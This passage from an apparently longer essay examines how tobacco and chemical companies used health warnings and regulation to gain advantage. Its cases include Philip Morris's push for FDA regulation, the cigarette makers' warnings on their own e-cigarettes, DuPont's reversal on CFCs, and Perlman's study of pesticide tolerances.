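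The American Cancer Society, which opposes smoking, supported Bero's research. The correlation also cannot show whether industry money changed the reviewers' minds or the companies found scientists who already agreed with them. Either way, a policymaker who counted articles on each side would have seen a more even dispute than existed among independent scientists.

### The 1998 settlement and the 2006 judgment

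In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, to accept limits on advertising and to release millions of internal documents.

The settlement also gave the companies some protection from newcomers. According to a legal analysis cited in Jonathan Adler's *Regulatory Obstacles to Harm Reduction* (2017), small manufacturers could join the agreement without paying in proportion to their sales, but only if they kept those sales at their earlier level, so a small company that took customers from Marlboro would lose the exemption. The payments also gave the states an interest in the industry's survival, and Philip Morris later encouraged governors to support federal regulation to preserve the payments.

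In September 1999 the federal government also sued the companies, under a racketeering law that Congress had written with organised crime in mind. Judge Kessler tried the case without a jury for nine months and ruled against them on 17 August 2006. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), a later opinion in the same case, she recalled making more than 4,000 findings of fact and seeing "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal enterprise. *Making Sense of the DOJ Ruling* quotes her conclusion that the companies had sold lethal products "with zeal, with deception".

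Kessler found fraud in most but not all of the areas the government had listed. The government had wanted the companies to hand over their illegal profits, but an earlier appeal ruling allowed her only to restrain future conduct, which she did partly by ordering them to publish corrective statements. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld her main findings in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

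### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Philip Morris and four other companies sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had never given the agency this power. Philip Morris then began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA that power.

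For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone searched more than 18,000 documents that the settlement had opened to the public and found about 3,000 that were relevant. Their main conclusion is that the company wanted legitimacy. Its polls in 1997 and 1998 found that 45 to 49 per cent of Americans viewed it unfavourably, and this hurt its share price, political influence and employee morale. Steve Parrish, then a senior vice president, told the board in March 2001 that regulation would help the public to see Philip Morris as a normal company. That month the company's pollsters had found that the share of adults who viewed it unfavourably fell from 50 to 35 per cent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

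In public, Philip Morris emphasised predictability, saying that businesses benefit from knowing the rules. It chose this explanation because twelve focus groups had told its researchers that they found business motives more believable than moral ones. The company had learned that people may believe a business that admits its self-interest, as well as one that speaks against it.

Philip Morris also hoped for fewer lawsuits. *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, a critical article from PR Watch, traces the company's internal "Regulatory Strategy Project" back to 1999. Anne Landman reports that a memo by Mark Berlind, one of the company's lawyers, had already recommended a new regulatory system that would preserve the principle that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking. The company then insisted that any new law keep a 1965 clause that courts had read as blocking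 some claims by injured smokers. Its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told a senator's staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill a bill that repealed the clause. In its defence against the racketeering suit, the company also cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed.

Finally, Philip Morris expected some kind of regulation anyway and wanted it while friendlier politicians held power. Republicans controlled Congress in early 2001, and the company had given their party $8.1 million since 1992, compared with $1.4 million for the Democrats.

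Philip Morris called the regulation it wanted "tough" but "reasonable". It accepted FDA authority over ingredients, as long as the agency could not remove all the nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It wanted warnings to cover no more than a quarter of the pack and contain no pictures, although Canada's new picture warnings were helping smokers to quit. It also wanted to keep the words "light" and "ultra light". For cigarettes marketed as less harmful, it wanted the FDA to consider only the benefit to an individual smoker. Health groups feared that such products might attract people who would otherwise have quit or never smoked, and they wanted the agency to count that harm too.

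One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that its rivals' opposition to the bill was good, because nobody would then see the bill as "pro-tobacco". The split among the companies also fits Salop and Scheffman's argument, which implies that companies will disagree over a rule that costs some of them more than others.

### Why health groups accepted the alliance

In 2001 Philip Morris backed two bills that the main health organisations opposed. In 2004 it endorsed a stronger bill from Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, which the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported. The Senate passed the bill, but it failed in negotiations with the House.

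The health groups had reasons to support the bill that did not depend on trusting the company. Michael Givel (2005) summarises their view that the FDA could restrict advertising, make companies disclose the dangers of tobacco and require less harmful products. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also argued that court verdicts, though welcome, could not replace a national policy. For forty years Congress had done little beyond requiring mild warnings and keeping cigarettes off television, so a bill with the largest manufacturer's support offered a rare chance for stronger regulation.

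Others thought the concessions were too great. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* points out that citizens might take "FDA regulation" to mean the agency's powers over medicines, when the 2004 bill offered weaker ones. Philip Morris's own research found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Ruth Malone told UCSF (2005), her university's news service, that this called for caution about any bill the company found acceptable. When a Philip Morris executive boasted of having "partnered" with the health groups, the groups wrote to demand that the company stop using the word.

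Malone and McDaniel suspected that Philip Morris had endorsed the 2004 bill knowing that it would fail, which would have improved the company's image without subjecting it to regulation. But the company kept supporting the legislation until it passed, which is evidence against their suspicion.

### The 2009 law and Marlboro's lead

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009. It gave the FDA power to set standards for tobacco products, required companies to disclose what their products contain, strengthened warnings, limited flavourings and advertising, and charged the companies fees to pay for this. It also required premarket review of new products, but exempted those on sale before 15 February 2007.

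Rival companies complained that the law would lock in Marlboro's lead. The limits on advertising explain this better than the exemption, which protected Reynolds's established brands as well as Marlboro. Such limits hurt smaller brands more because advertising is their main way of winning customers, while most smokers already know the leading brand. Calfee had found that the 1955 rules had the same effect, since they took away small companies' best means of competing with large ones. Adler, who opposes strict FDA control of e-cigarettes, argues that Altria, the renamed parent company of Philip Morris, expected the law both to limit competition and to protect it from lawsuits.

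According to *Is low-nicotine Marlboro snus really snus?*, Marlboro had about 40 per cent of the American cigarette market shortly before the Act. Ten years later it had slightly more than 40 per cent. Rivals had predicted this, but Marlboro's share would also have held steady if the Act had made no difference. Philip Morris took little market share from other cigarette makers, so if it gained from the Act, it did so by keeping share it might otherwise have lost, by facing fewer lawsuits, or by hindering new kinds of nicotine product. E-cigarettes reached the American market in 2006, but most arrived after the exemption date, and they came under the Act in 2016.

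### An admission that had become useful

Philip Morris did not exaggerate the danger of cigarettes. In October 1997 it told a Senate committee that nicotine had "mild pharmacological effects" and that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". By then the Surgeon General had been warning about lung cancer for 33 years. McDaniel and Malone put the number of Americans killed by smoking at about 440,000 a year, so the company's later description of cigarettes as a "risky product" was still restrained.

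By the late 1990s, cigarette makers had less to lose than in the 1980s by admitting that smoking was harmful and addictive, although the facts had not changed. As long as they defended smoking as a free choice, addiction was the argument they most feared. Once Philip Morris had paid the states and accepted that the public knew the dangers, it could use that knowledge as a defence by arguing that an adult who smoked despite an honest warning had chosen the risk and was responsible for it. McDaniel and Malone object that this argument ignores how addiction limits choice. An admission also frightened away few customers (d in the earlier formula was close to zero), since by 1997 hardly anyone was hearing the news for the first time.

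Philip Morris did not become candid about everything. After the National Cancer Institute reported in 2001 that light cigarettes were no safer, the company refused to drop the word "light" and called it a useful guide to taste. In July 2004, while the company was presenting itself to Congress as reformed, Judge Kessler ruled that eleven of its executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million and barred all eleven from testifying. The corrective statements she ordered in 2006, reprinted in James Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies*, had to begin with a notice that a federal court had required them. Ten years later the companies were still arguing over the remedies in her court.

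## How tobacco companies came to warn against their own e-cigarettes

Small companies built the American e-cigarette business, and the cigarette makers entered it late. Lorillard bought the Blu brand in April 2012, and Altria's MarkTen and Reynolds's Vuse followed in 2013. Craver (2014), in *Reynolds American wants FDA to ban vapor e-cigs*, gives an analyst's estimate that Reynolds took in $6.4 billion from cigarettes that year and hardly anything from e-cigarettes. When smokers switched to vaping, the cigarette makers lost customers, who at first usually bought another company's device. Altria and Reynolds therefore had much less to fear from bad news about e-cigarettes than most companies have from bad news about their own products.

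### What the packs warned of

Richtel (2014), in *Dire Warnings by Big Tobacco on E-Smoking*, compared the companies' warnings on e-cigarettes with those on cigarettes. The MarkTen e-cigarette warning described nicotine as "very toxic by inhalation, in contact with the skin, or if swallowed". The Vuse warning was milder but still went further than any on a cigarette pack. Both companies added that their e-cigarettes were not a way to quit smoking.

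| Product | Who chose the words | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| MarkTen | Altria | Addiction, poisoning, dizziness, nausea, stomach pain, worse asthma; unsuitable for people with heart disease, high blood pressure or diabetes |
| Vuse | Reynolds | Addiction; unsuitable for people with heart conditions, high blood pressure or diabetes, or who take medicine for depression or asthma |
| A pack of Marlboro | US government | Harm to the baby if a pregnant woman smokes |

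The comparison with the Marlboro pack is slightly unfair, because American law required four short warnings to rotate among cigarette packs, and one of the other three named lung cancer and heart disease. None of the four mentioned nicotine. Altria's spokesman, William Phelps, replied that the government had mandated the cigarette warnings. However, the company was free to add its own. Reynolds had successfully sued to keep more graphic warnings off cigarettes.

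Cigarette makers were not the only companies to warn about e-cigarettes. Shang and Chaloupka (2017), in *The Trend of Voluntary Warnings in Electronic Nicotine Delivery System Magazine Advertisements*, examined 907 advertisements that ran up to March 2015 and found that Mistic, which no big tobacco company owned, also listed the dangers of nicotine in detail. Blu dropped a warning about birth defects, worded to suit a California law, after Lorillard bought the brand. It was printing a nicotine warning again only by October 2014, six months after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed one. MarkTen's advertisements had carried a nicotine warning since September 2013, before the proposal.

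Lorillard also made cigarettes, so owning a cigarette business does not by itself explain the warnings. But its e-cigarette brand, Blu, had 41 per cent of the American market in 2014, so Lorillard had far more to lose than Altria or Reynolds by frightening buyers. It told the FDA that an expert panel had estimated e-cigarettes to be 4 per cent as harmful as conventional cigarettes.

### How far the warnings went beyond the evidence

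Cynthia Cabrera, who ran a trade association for e-cigarette companies, called the MarkTen warning "disingenuous" because nicotine is not very toxic in the doses that e-cigarettes deliver. The warning was defensible as a description of concentrated nicotine, which is poisonous and can make a child who drinks the liquid seriously ill, but it was much less accurate about the effects of normal use by adults.

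Independent evidence at the time suggested that vaping was far safer than smoking. According to Tobacco Watcher's *What Should Public Health Officials Be Doing About E-Cigarettes?*, Public Health England reported in 2015 that e-cigarettes can reduce the health risks of smoking by 95 per cent. Figures like this and the panel's 4 per cent are expert judgements. E-cigarettes had been on sale for less than ten years, so nobody could yet have measured their effect on cancer. Even so, the estimated difference in risk was large enough that a smoker who read Altria's two packs side by side and concluded that MarkTen was the more dangerous product would have been badly misled.

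Later evidence supports the ranking, but the number remains uncertain. R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind*, a think-tank paper from November 2026, notes that the FDA regards tobacco products that do not burn as generally less risky than cigarettes. It also cites a 2026 Cochrane review, a systematic survey of trials, which found strong evidence that e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine patches and gum do. The evidence on long-term harm is less clear.

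Cigarettes are the wrong comparison when judging the risk of e-cigarettes to a teenager who has never smoked. By 2015, according to Shang and Chaloupka, 16 per cent of American high-school students used e-cigarettes, more than smoked cigarettes. The same label had to serve teenagers who had never smoked and forty-year-olds who smoked a pack a day, even though a stern warning could be right for only the teenagers.

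### What the warnings did to smokers' beliefs

In November 2014, Lee, Shafer and colleagues showed 801 American adult smokers, some of whom also used e-cigarettes, a picture of a MarkTen pack. They randomly assigned each person to see the pack with or without the warning. *Effect of a Voluntary E-cigarette Warning Label on Risk Perceptions* (2016) reports that among people who only smoked, the odds of agreeing that MarkTen contained "dangerous chemicals" were 3.68 times as high with the warning. Among people who used both products, they were 2.97 times as high. Both groups were also more likely to call the product dangerous to their health when they saw the warning.

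An odds ratio makes the effect look bigger than it is, because odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't. If 40 per cent of smokers would have agreed without the warning, odds 3.68 times as high mean that about 71 per cent agreed after seeing it, which is still a large change from a single look at a label.

The experiment recorded people's opinions, not what they later smoked. The closest it came to measuring behaviour was asking people who used both cigarettes and e-cigarettes about the warning, and 42 per cent said it made them think about giving up e-cigarettes. Some of them may have wanted to quit nicotine altogether, but Shang and Chaloupka raise the worse possibility that they would go back to cigarettes alone.

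Wackowski, Hammond and colleagues (2016), in *Smokers’ and E-Cigarette Users’ Perceptions about E-Cigarette Warning Statements*, held six discussion groups in New Jersey with 14 people who used e-cigarettes and 13 who only smoked. Participants rated the effectiveness of six possible warnings from 1 to 5 and explained their reactions. The best-rated warning, which was also the closest to MarkTen's wording, described the liquid as poisonous and told users to keep it off their skin. It received a 4 or 5 from 89 per cent of participants. A statement that the health effects were unknown averaged only 2.18, and one participant said "they could put that on a box of pizza".

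Many of the same people thought the strongest warnings were exaggerated. Several e-cigarette users had spilled the liquid on their skin or swallowed a little without harm. At least one smoker joked that she would rather stick with her cigarettes. The comments of 27 volunteers cannot show how common that reaction is, but they do show how a warning label might lead a smoker to decide not to switch.

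Both studies made people look at the warnings, which shoppers mostly don't do. Shang and Chaloupka report that an experiment by Mays and others found that people paid little attention to warnings in printed e-cigarette advertisements. Economics for Health's *New Tobacconomics Research Explores the Effect of Voluntary Health Warning Messages* reports a survey that found insufficient evidence of any link between exposure to such advertisements and beliefs about the relative harm of e-cigarettes. The MarkTen label could therefore change the mind of someone who read it, but probably few people did.

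### What Reynolds asked the FDA to ban

Reynolds's request to the FDA could have had a much larger effect than any label. The two main types of e-cigarette are closed and open devices. In a closed device, the manufacturer seals in the liquid and sells the replacement cartridges. In an open device, the user fills a tank with any liquid and can often change the battery or voltage. Independent companies made most of the open devices, and specialist "vape shops" sold them, often mixing the liquids on site. CDC's *E-Cigarette Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2016), a report of the Surgeon General, puts the American market in 2014 at $2.5 billion, with tanks and similar devices making up 60 per cent.

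Reynolds sold only closed devices. In August 2014 it urged the FDA, in a 119-page submission, to "ban open system e-cigarettes, including all component parts". Failing that, Reynolds wanted the agency to treat vape shops as manufacturers, which would subject them to inspections, production standards and premarket review. Altria and Lorillard made milder recommendations.

Reynolds argued that users and shops could tamper with open devices or add other substances to them. It also said that many of the products came from foreign factories beyond the reach of FDA inspectors, and that sellers offered sweet-flavoured liquids without child-resistant packaging. Much of this was true. The Surgeon General likewise reported that closed devices carry less risk of spills, nicotine overdose and accidental swallowing, and that people used some open ones for cannabis. Scott Ballin, a former chairman of an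 anti-smoking coalition, expected the FDA to restrict tanks severely for the reasons Reynolds gave.

Closed devices shared some of these hazards. Chinese factories made more than 95 per cent of the world's e-cigarettes, and the makers of MarkTen and Blu, both closed devices, sent their liquid to China for assembly. Reynolds had its own plant in North Carolina, but that was a reason to inspect factories rather than ban open devices. A packaging rule would have dealt with the danger to children, and Cabrera's association was already asking for one. Tampering was the only problem that would have taken a ban on open devices to solve.

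Reynolds's chief executive, Susan Cameron, also told investors that smokers were moving to tanks because the cigarette look-alikes did not give them enough nicotine. She called open tanks "really not appropriate", since people could put whatever they wanted in them. VMR Products (2014), a rival that sold both types, called the request "transparently self-serving". Gregory Conley of the American Vaping Association cited surveys in which users of open devices were more likely to have stopped smoking. The people in those surveys had chosen their own devices, so the most determined quitters may have preferred tanks.

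### Motives and replies

Critics suspected that the companies wanted to keep smokers smoking, which is financially plausible. Suppose a company earns $2,000 million a year from cigarettes and $10 million from e-cigarettes. Even if a warning wiped out its e-cigarette profit, the company would break even as long as the warning kept one smoker in 200 from giving up cigarettes. But this works only if the label puts people off vaping in general. If a smoker reads the MarkTen pack and buys an unlabelled rival, Altria loses a sale of both products. Phelps denied the charge and pointed to Altria's efforts to lead the new category. Reynolds promoted and discounted Vuse so heavily that by the end of 2014 it was the best-selling brand in the shops that market researchers tracked.

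A second suspicion was that the companies wanted rules that small firms could not afford. This fits the Reynolds submission better than the labels, which cost rivals nothing. It also fits Altria's request that shops sell e-cigarettes only with a clerk's help. According to the Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, small makers objected that this would move their products behind the counter, onto shelves that the tobacco companies often supplied and branded. Altria answered that retailers choose where to display products. Reynolds said it wanted "a level playing-field". Neither reply addresses the effect on small firms, which Altria's spokesman admitted he could not predict.

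The cigarette makers did not all want the same rules. Philip Morris International supported the European Union's decision to make companies notify regulators six months before launching a product. British American Tobacco's e-cigarette unit sided with a small British company fighting the requirement in court. A manager at Japan Tobacco International warned that very strict rules would drive out small firms and take away the category's "spark".

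Most of the experts whom Richtel consulted thought the labels were chiefly a cheap protection against lawsuits and a way to look responsible. Robert Proctor, a historian of the industry, believed that tobacco companies "do everything for legal reasons". The legal explanation fits more of the evidence than the other theories. It accounts for the long list of medical conditions, which would help a lawyer defending a claim from a customer with a weak heart, and for the similar warning on Mistic, a brand with no cigarette business to protect. It also explains why the companies were willing to use such alarming words, since they did not expect many people to read them.

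Altria said it wanted to "openly and honestly communicate about health effects", using scientific research and earlier nicotine warnings. Some of its staff may well have believed this. Robert Jackler of Stanford objected that Marlboro carried no such text. In Altria's partial defence, Philip Morris had changed its policy and by then had campaigned for years to have the FDA regulate cigarettes, and a company that expected regulation might write its labels accordingly. But in 2014 the FDA was proposing a much shorter warning.

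### The 2016 rule

The FDA's final rule, published in May 2016, required a warning that the product contained nicotine and that "nicotine is an addictive chemical". The required warning did not mention poisoning, asthma or heart disease, so Altria had volunteered far more than the regulator required.

The FDA did not ban open devices, but Reynolds got its second choice, which was to have vape shops that mix their own liquids regulated as manufacturers. *Final deeming regulation at a glance*, a summary by the anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative, lists these shops among the manufacturers under the rule. This may not have been a result of lobbying, because the law already defined a manufacturer as anyone who assembles or processes a tobacco product, according to an FDA email reproduced in *FDA and bringing new vaping products to market*.

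Premarket review was the heavier burden because almost no e-cigarette was old enough for the exemption in the 2009 Act. A company had to show that its product would benefit public health, which in practice means helping adult smokers switch without attracting teenagers. Each product needs its own authorisation, so small sellers face the problem that Huber described for pesticides. If an application cost $500,000, a company that sold ten million cartridges would spend five cents on each, while a shop that sold 5,000 bottles of one mixture would spend $100 on each and need another application for the next flavour.

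For several years the FDA let existing products stay on sale without authorisation. In July 2019 a court ordered it to require applications, according to *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*, an audit by the health department's inspector general. *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, shows that manufacturers filed more than 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over a thousand in the previous two years. The FDA took 507 days on average to finish a review, and almost 132,000 applications were still pending at the end of 2025.

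Reynolds's Vuse became the first e-cigarette to win FDA authorisation, in 2021. Altria withdrew MarkTen in 2018 and later bought NJOY. NJOY and Juul have also won authorisation. By May 2026 the FDA had authorised only 39 vapour products, according to *Final Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* by NACS, the convenience stores' trade association.

Glas, a small Los Angeles company, applied in 2021 and waited until May 2026 to receive the first authorisation for fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas products often switched completely, but that the mango and blueberry versions did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA had previously expected flavoured products to show an added benefit, but it waived the requirement because Glas makes users unlock each device, which the agency thought would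 keep young people away.

### A market the rule did not control

The rule raised costs only for sellers who obeyed it. Unauthorised products, many of them cheap flavoured disposables, went on sale anyway. The GAO cites a government estimate that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were available in June 2024, most without authorisation. Officials seized 3 million illegal e-cigarettes that October. *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (Burr, 2026) gives an estimate that 86 per cent of e-cigarettes in the country are illicit. Richard Burr, a former senator for North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, wants the FDA to authorise more products, but the government estimate also indicates that most products on sale are unauthorised.

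If that estimate is right, all the authorised companies together supply about one e-cigarette in seven. Salop and Scheffman's argument that a large firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs assumes that the rivals pay those costs or leave. Here many independent makers who followed the law faced years of uncertainty, while sellers who ignored it offered flavours that the authorised companies could not legally match. In 2025 NJOY, a brand owned by Altria, which had long campaigned for FDA regulation, sued the FDA over the agency's delay in deciding on flavoured products. Regulatory Oversight's *FDA Sued Over Years-Long Internal Review of Flavored ENDS MDO* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the case, describes illicit products flooding the market while authorised ones face artificial limits.

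In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the court found the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban". A month later the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to write new rules to replace the current review system, citing the illicit market, the pace of new products and its own experience with applications.

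## Refrigerant and pesticide makers that turned against their own older products

The cigarette makers put their sternest warnings on e-cigarettes, a new product that threatened an old and very profitable one. Some chemical companies, by contrast, told governments that their old product was harmful once they had a newer and more profitable one to sell.

An old chemical often earns its inventor little, because the patents have run out and other companies make it too. If the inventor then develops a replacement that others cannot easily copy, the old chemical becomes the replacement's main competitor. Few customers will pay more for the new one while the cheap one is still on sale. A ban removes the cheaper option for everyone, and the obvious argument for a ban is that the old chemical is dangerous.

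Suppose manufacturers sell 100 million pounds of an old chemical a year at a profit of 5 cents a pound, and its inventor has half the market. The inventor earns $2.5 million a year. After a ban, 60 per cent of the business disappears because customers find other ways to do the job, and the rest buy a replacement that earns a profit of 50 cents a pound. If the inventor keeps half of the remaining market, it earns $10 million. If new factories cost $5 million a year, it still earns $5 million, twice its old profit. It would match its old profit even if 70 per cent of the business had disappeared.

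In the earlier formula, a warning was profitable when the company's share of the industry's profit rose by enough to outweigh d, the proportion by which that profit fell. Here the company's share stays the same, but d is negative because the industry's total profit rises from $5 million to $20 million, even though customers buy much less. If a patent also keeps other companies from making the replacement, the company's share rises too.

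### DuPont's defence of Freon

General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in its laboratories in the 1920s. They were cheap and, unlike some earlier refrigerants, not poisonous. Multinational Monitor (1990) describes how Thomas Midgley, who had washed his hands in tetraethyl lead for reporters, demonstrated the new chemicals by inhaling one and blowing out a candle with it. DuPont sold them as Freon for use in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and for cleaning electronic parts.

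In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

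A DuPont vice president told Congress that year that the theory was "purely speculative". DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, and it led the industry's resistance. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a study that DuPont officials helped with, DuPont and other companies put $3 million to $5 million into university research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. They also warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. In newspaper advertisements, DuPont's chairman promised that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of these compounds". Ethyl had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

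Customers began to abandon CFCs before the research was finished. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its sprays, other companies followed, and in 1978 the US government banned most aerosol uses. In an analysis of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, Smith (1998) estimates that the company lost a third of its CFC business. Factories stood partly idle and prices stayed low. From 1974 to 1979, DuPont's after-tax income from CFCs was only 1.6 per cent of sales.

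In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had forecast that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to extend the controls and eventually ban the chemicals. DuPont helped to found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. By 1983 the Academy had cut its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's 1979 statement that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. That was true, but the company did not mention that this was because the theory predicted a gradual loss over many decades.

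DuPont's spending on substitutes is harder to defend. In the 1970s it spent $3 million to $4 million a year looking for them. Its scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s it spent nothing, despite having promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that substitutes could not compete on price while CFCs remained on sale.

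### The turn in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, far faster than anyone had predicted. Newspapers wrote about a "hole" before anyone knew whether chlorine was the cause. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an environmental group's account of its own campaign, a lawsuit settlement also required the EPA to decide on American CFC production by 1986.

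By that June, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. That month two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario led to a significant loss of ozone. In September DuPont announced that it would support an international agreement to limit emissions.

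In the announcement, DuPont said it still saw "no immediate hazard" from emissions at their current level, but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and every model predicted serious depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times that level. The company also said that neither the market nor the law had given companies a reason to develop substitutes, and that with the right incentives these could be on sale in about five years.

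According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Making them took difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a handful of large companies could do it. Customers could bear the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not pay it voluntarily, so only a government rule could create the market.

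DuPont also had a reason to want a treaty instead of an American law. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the 1978 American ban on CFCs in aerosols, while European companies kept selling CFCs for that use. Steed expected strict American rules in any case, and a treaty would also bind the Europeans. The European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes.

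Smith found that between 1986 and 1988 DuPont's research spending on CFC substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half its usual research spending. DuPont's large investments came after September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. By 1993 the company had invested more than $500 million. This suggests that DuPont supported regulation because it was confident it could develop replacements, and that it built the factories once the law had guaranteed customers.

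### March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1970s promise. The Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, reported Heckert's reply of 4 March, in which he repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, published measurements showing that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica the previous year had also linked the hole to chlorine. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, but gave no date.

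The paper's longer report, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, adds that DuPont's analysis now showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even under the treaty. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. Maxwell and Briscoe do not dispute this but argue that the company had already settled the commercial question in 1986. They also report that one vice president wanted DuPont to announce first because another producer might otherwise get the credit.

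DuPont was slow to stop making CFCs. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The following year its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995. The disruption did not happen. Demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected, and the price of substitutes was not a serious obstacle. DuPont had exaggerated the cost of giving up CFCs, as opponents of lead limits had exaggerated how much oil the limits would waste.

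### Profit, science and the patent story

DuPont probably did not turn against Freon because its patent ran out, though this is a popular explanation. Toth, a commentator at the Daily Torch, points out that the EPA began banning Freon in 1978 and says that DuPont's patent expired in 1979. But Smith dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, some forty years before DuPont changed its policy in 1986. DuPont also fought the 1978 restrictions and lost a large part of its sales. Its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the decision, and although they had an interest in saying so, the dates support their account.

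The story is partly true. CFCs were barely profitable, partly because any chemical company could make them, while the replacements were expected to earn more because few companies had the technology. When developing countries pressed for a right to that technology in 1990, the industrial countries refused to make licensing compulsory.

Glas, the director of DuPont's Freon division, said in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's views had evolved with the best available information. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the sequence of forecasts. In 1980, when the official forecast was a 16 per cent loss of ozone, DuPont opposed further controls because it found the evidence too weak. It accepted controls in 1986, when DuPont itself said that computer models showed no significant change for decades. The company did have scientific reasons to reconsider, since the Antarctic hole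 had made those models look less trustworthy and production was growing again.

Profit alone does not explain when DuPont stopped opposing CFC controls. CFC margins had been thin since the 1970s, and DuPont already knew that substitutes would cost more and sell for more, yet it fought controls until 1986. Its position changed when the ozone hole made regulation likely. Customers who expected a limit on CFCs would start looking for substitutes, and DuPont wanted to be the one selling those substitutes. The science therefore influenced DuPont partly through politics. The March 1988 decision is the best evidence that the science also had a direct effect, because commercial conditions had not changed in the twenty days between Heckert's refusal and his reversal. But DuPont also expected the new findings to bring stricter rules.

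The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who bought its most profitable remaining CFC, found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. Congress also imposed a windfall tax in 1990 to capture some of the money that producers would earn as CFCs became scarce.

### Perlman's evidence from pesticides

DuPont's conduct might have been unusual, but Rebecca Perlman, a political scientist at Princeton, looked for the same behaviour across a whole industry. In *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), she argues that companies routinely use safety regulation to get rid of their own older products. Regulators know much less about a chemical than its maker does and rely on the maker for data. While a patent lasts, the maker has a strong incentive to supply reassuring studies. After it expires, the maker may gain by supplying unfavourable studies or no data.

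Perlman chose pesticides because the United States has thousands of separate rules for them, enough for statistical analysis, and because companies' requests to change the rules are public. *Pesticide companies leverage regulations for financial gains* (2019), a Princeton news release, outlines her method. She tracked changes between 1996 and 2015 in "tolerances", the maximum residue of a pesticide that the law allows on each food. After she accounted for a pesticide's main safety characteristics, its age and profitability still mattered significantly, which they should not have if safety alone drove the changes. The rules tended to become stricter for older, less profitable chemicals.

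The petitions help rule out an innocent explanation for this result, that older pesticides may be worse in ways her safety measures missed. Companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. In later work, Perlman compared the companies with farm groups, which also petition the EPA. Farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter rules for a pesticide whose patent had expired, whereas companies systematically sought stricter rules for those pesticides and looser rules for products still under patent.

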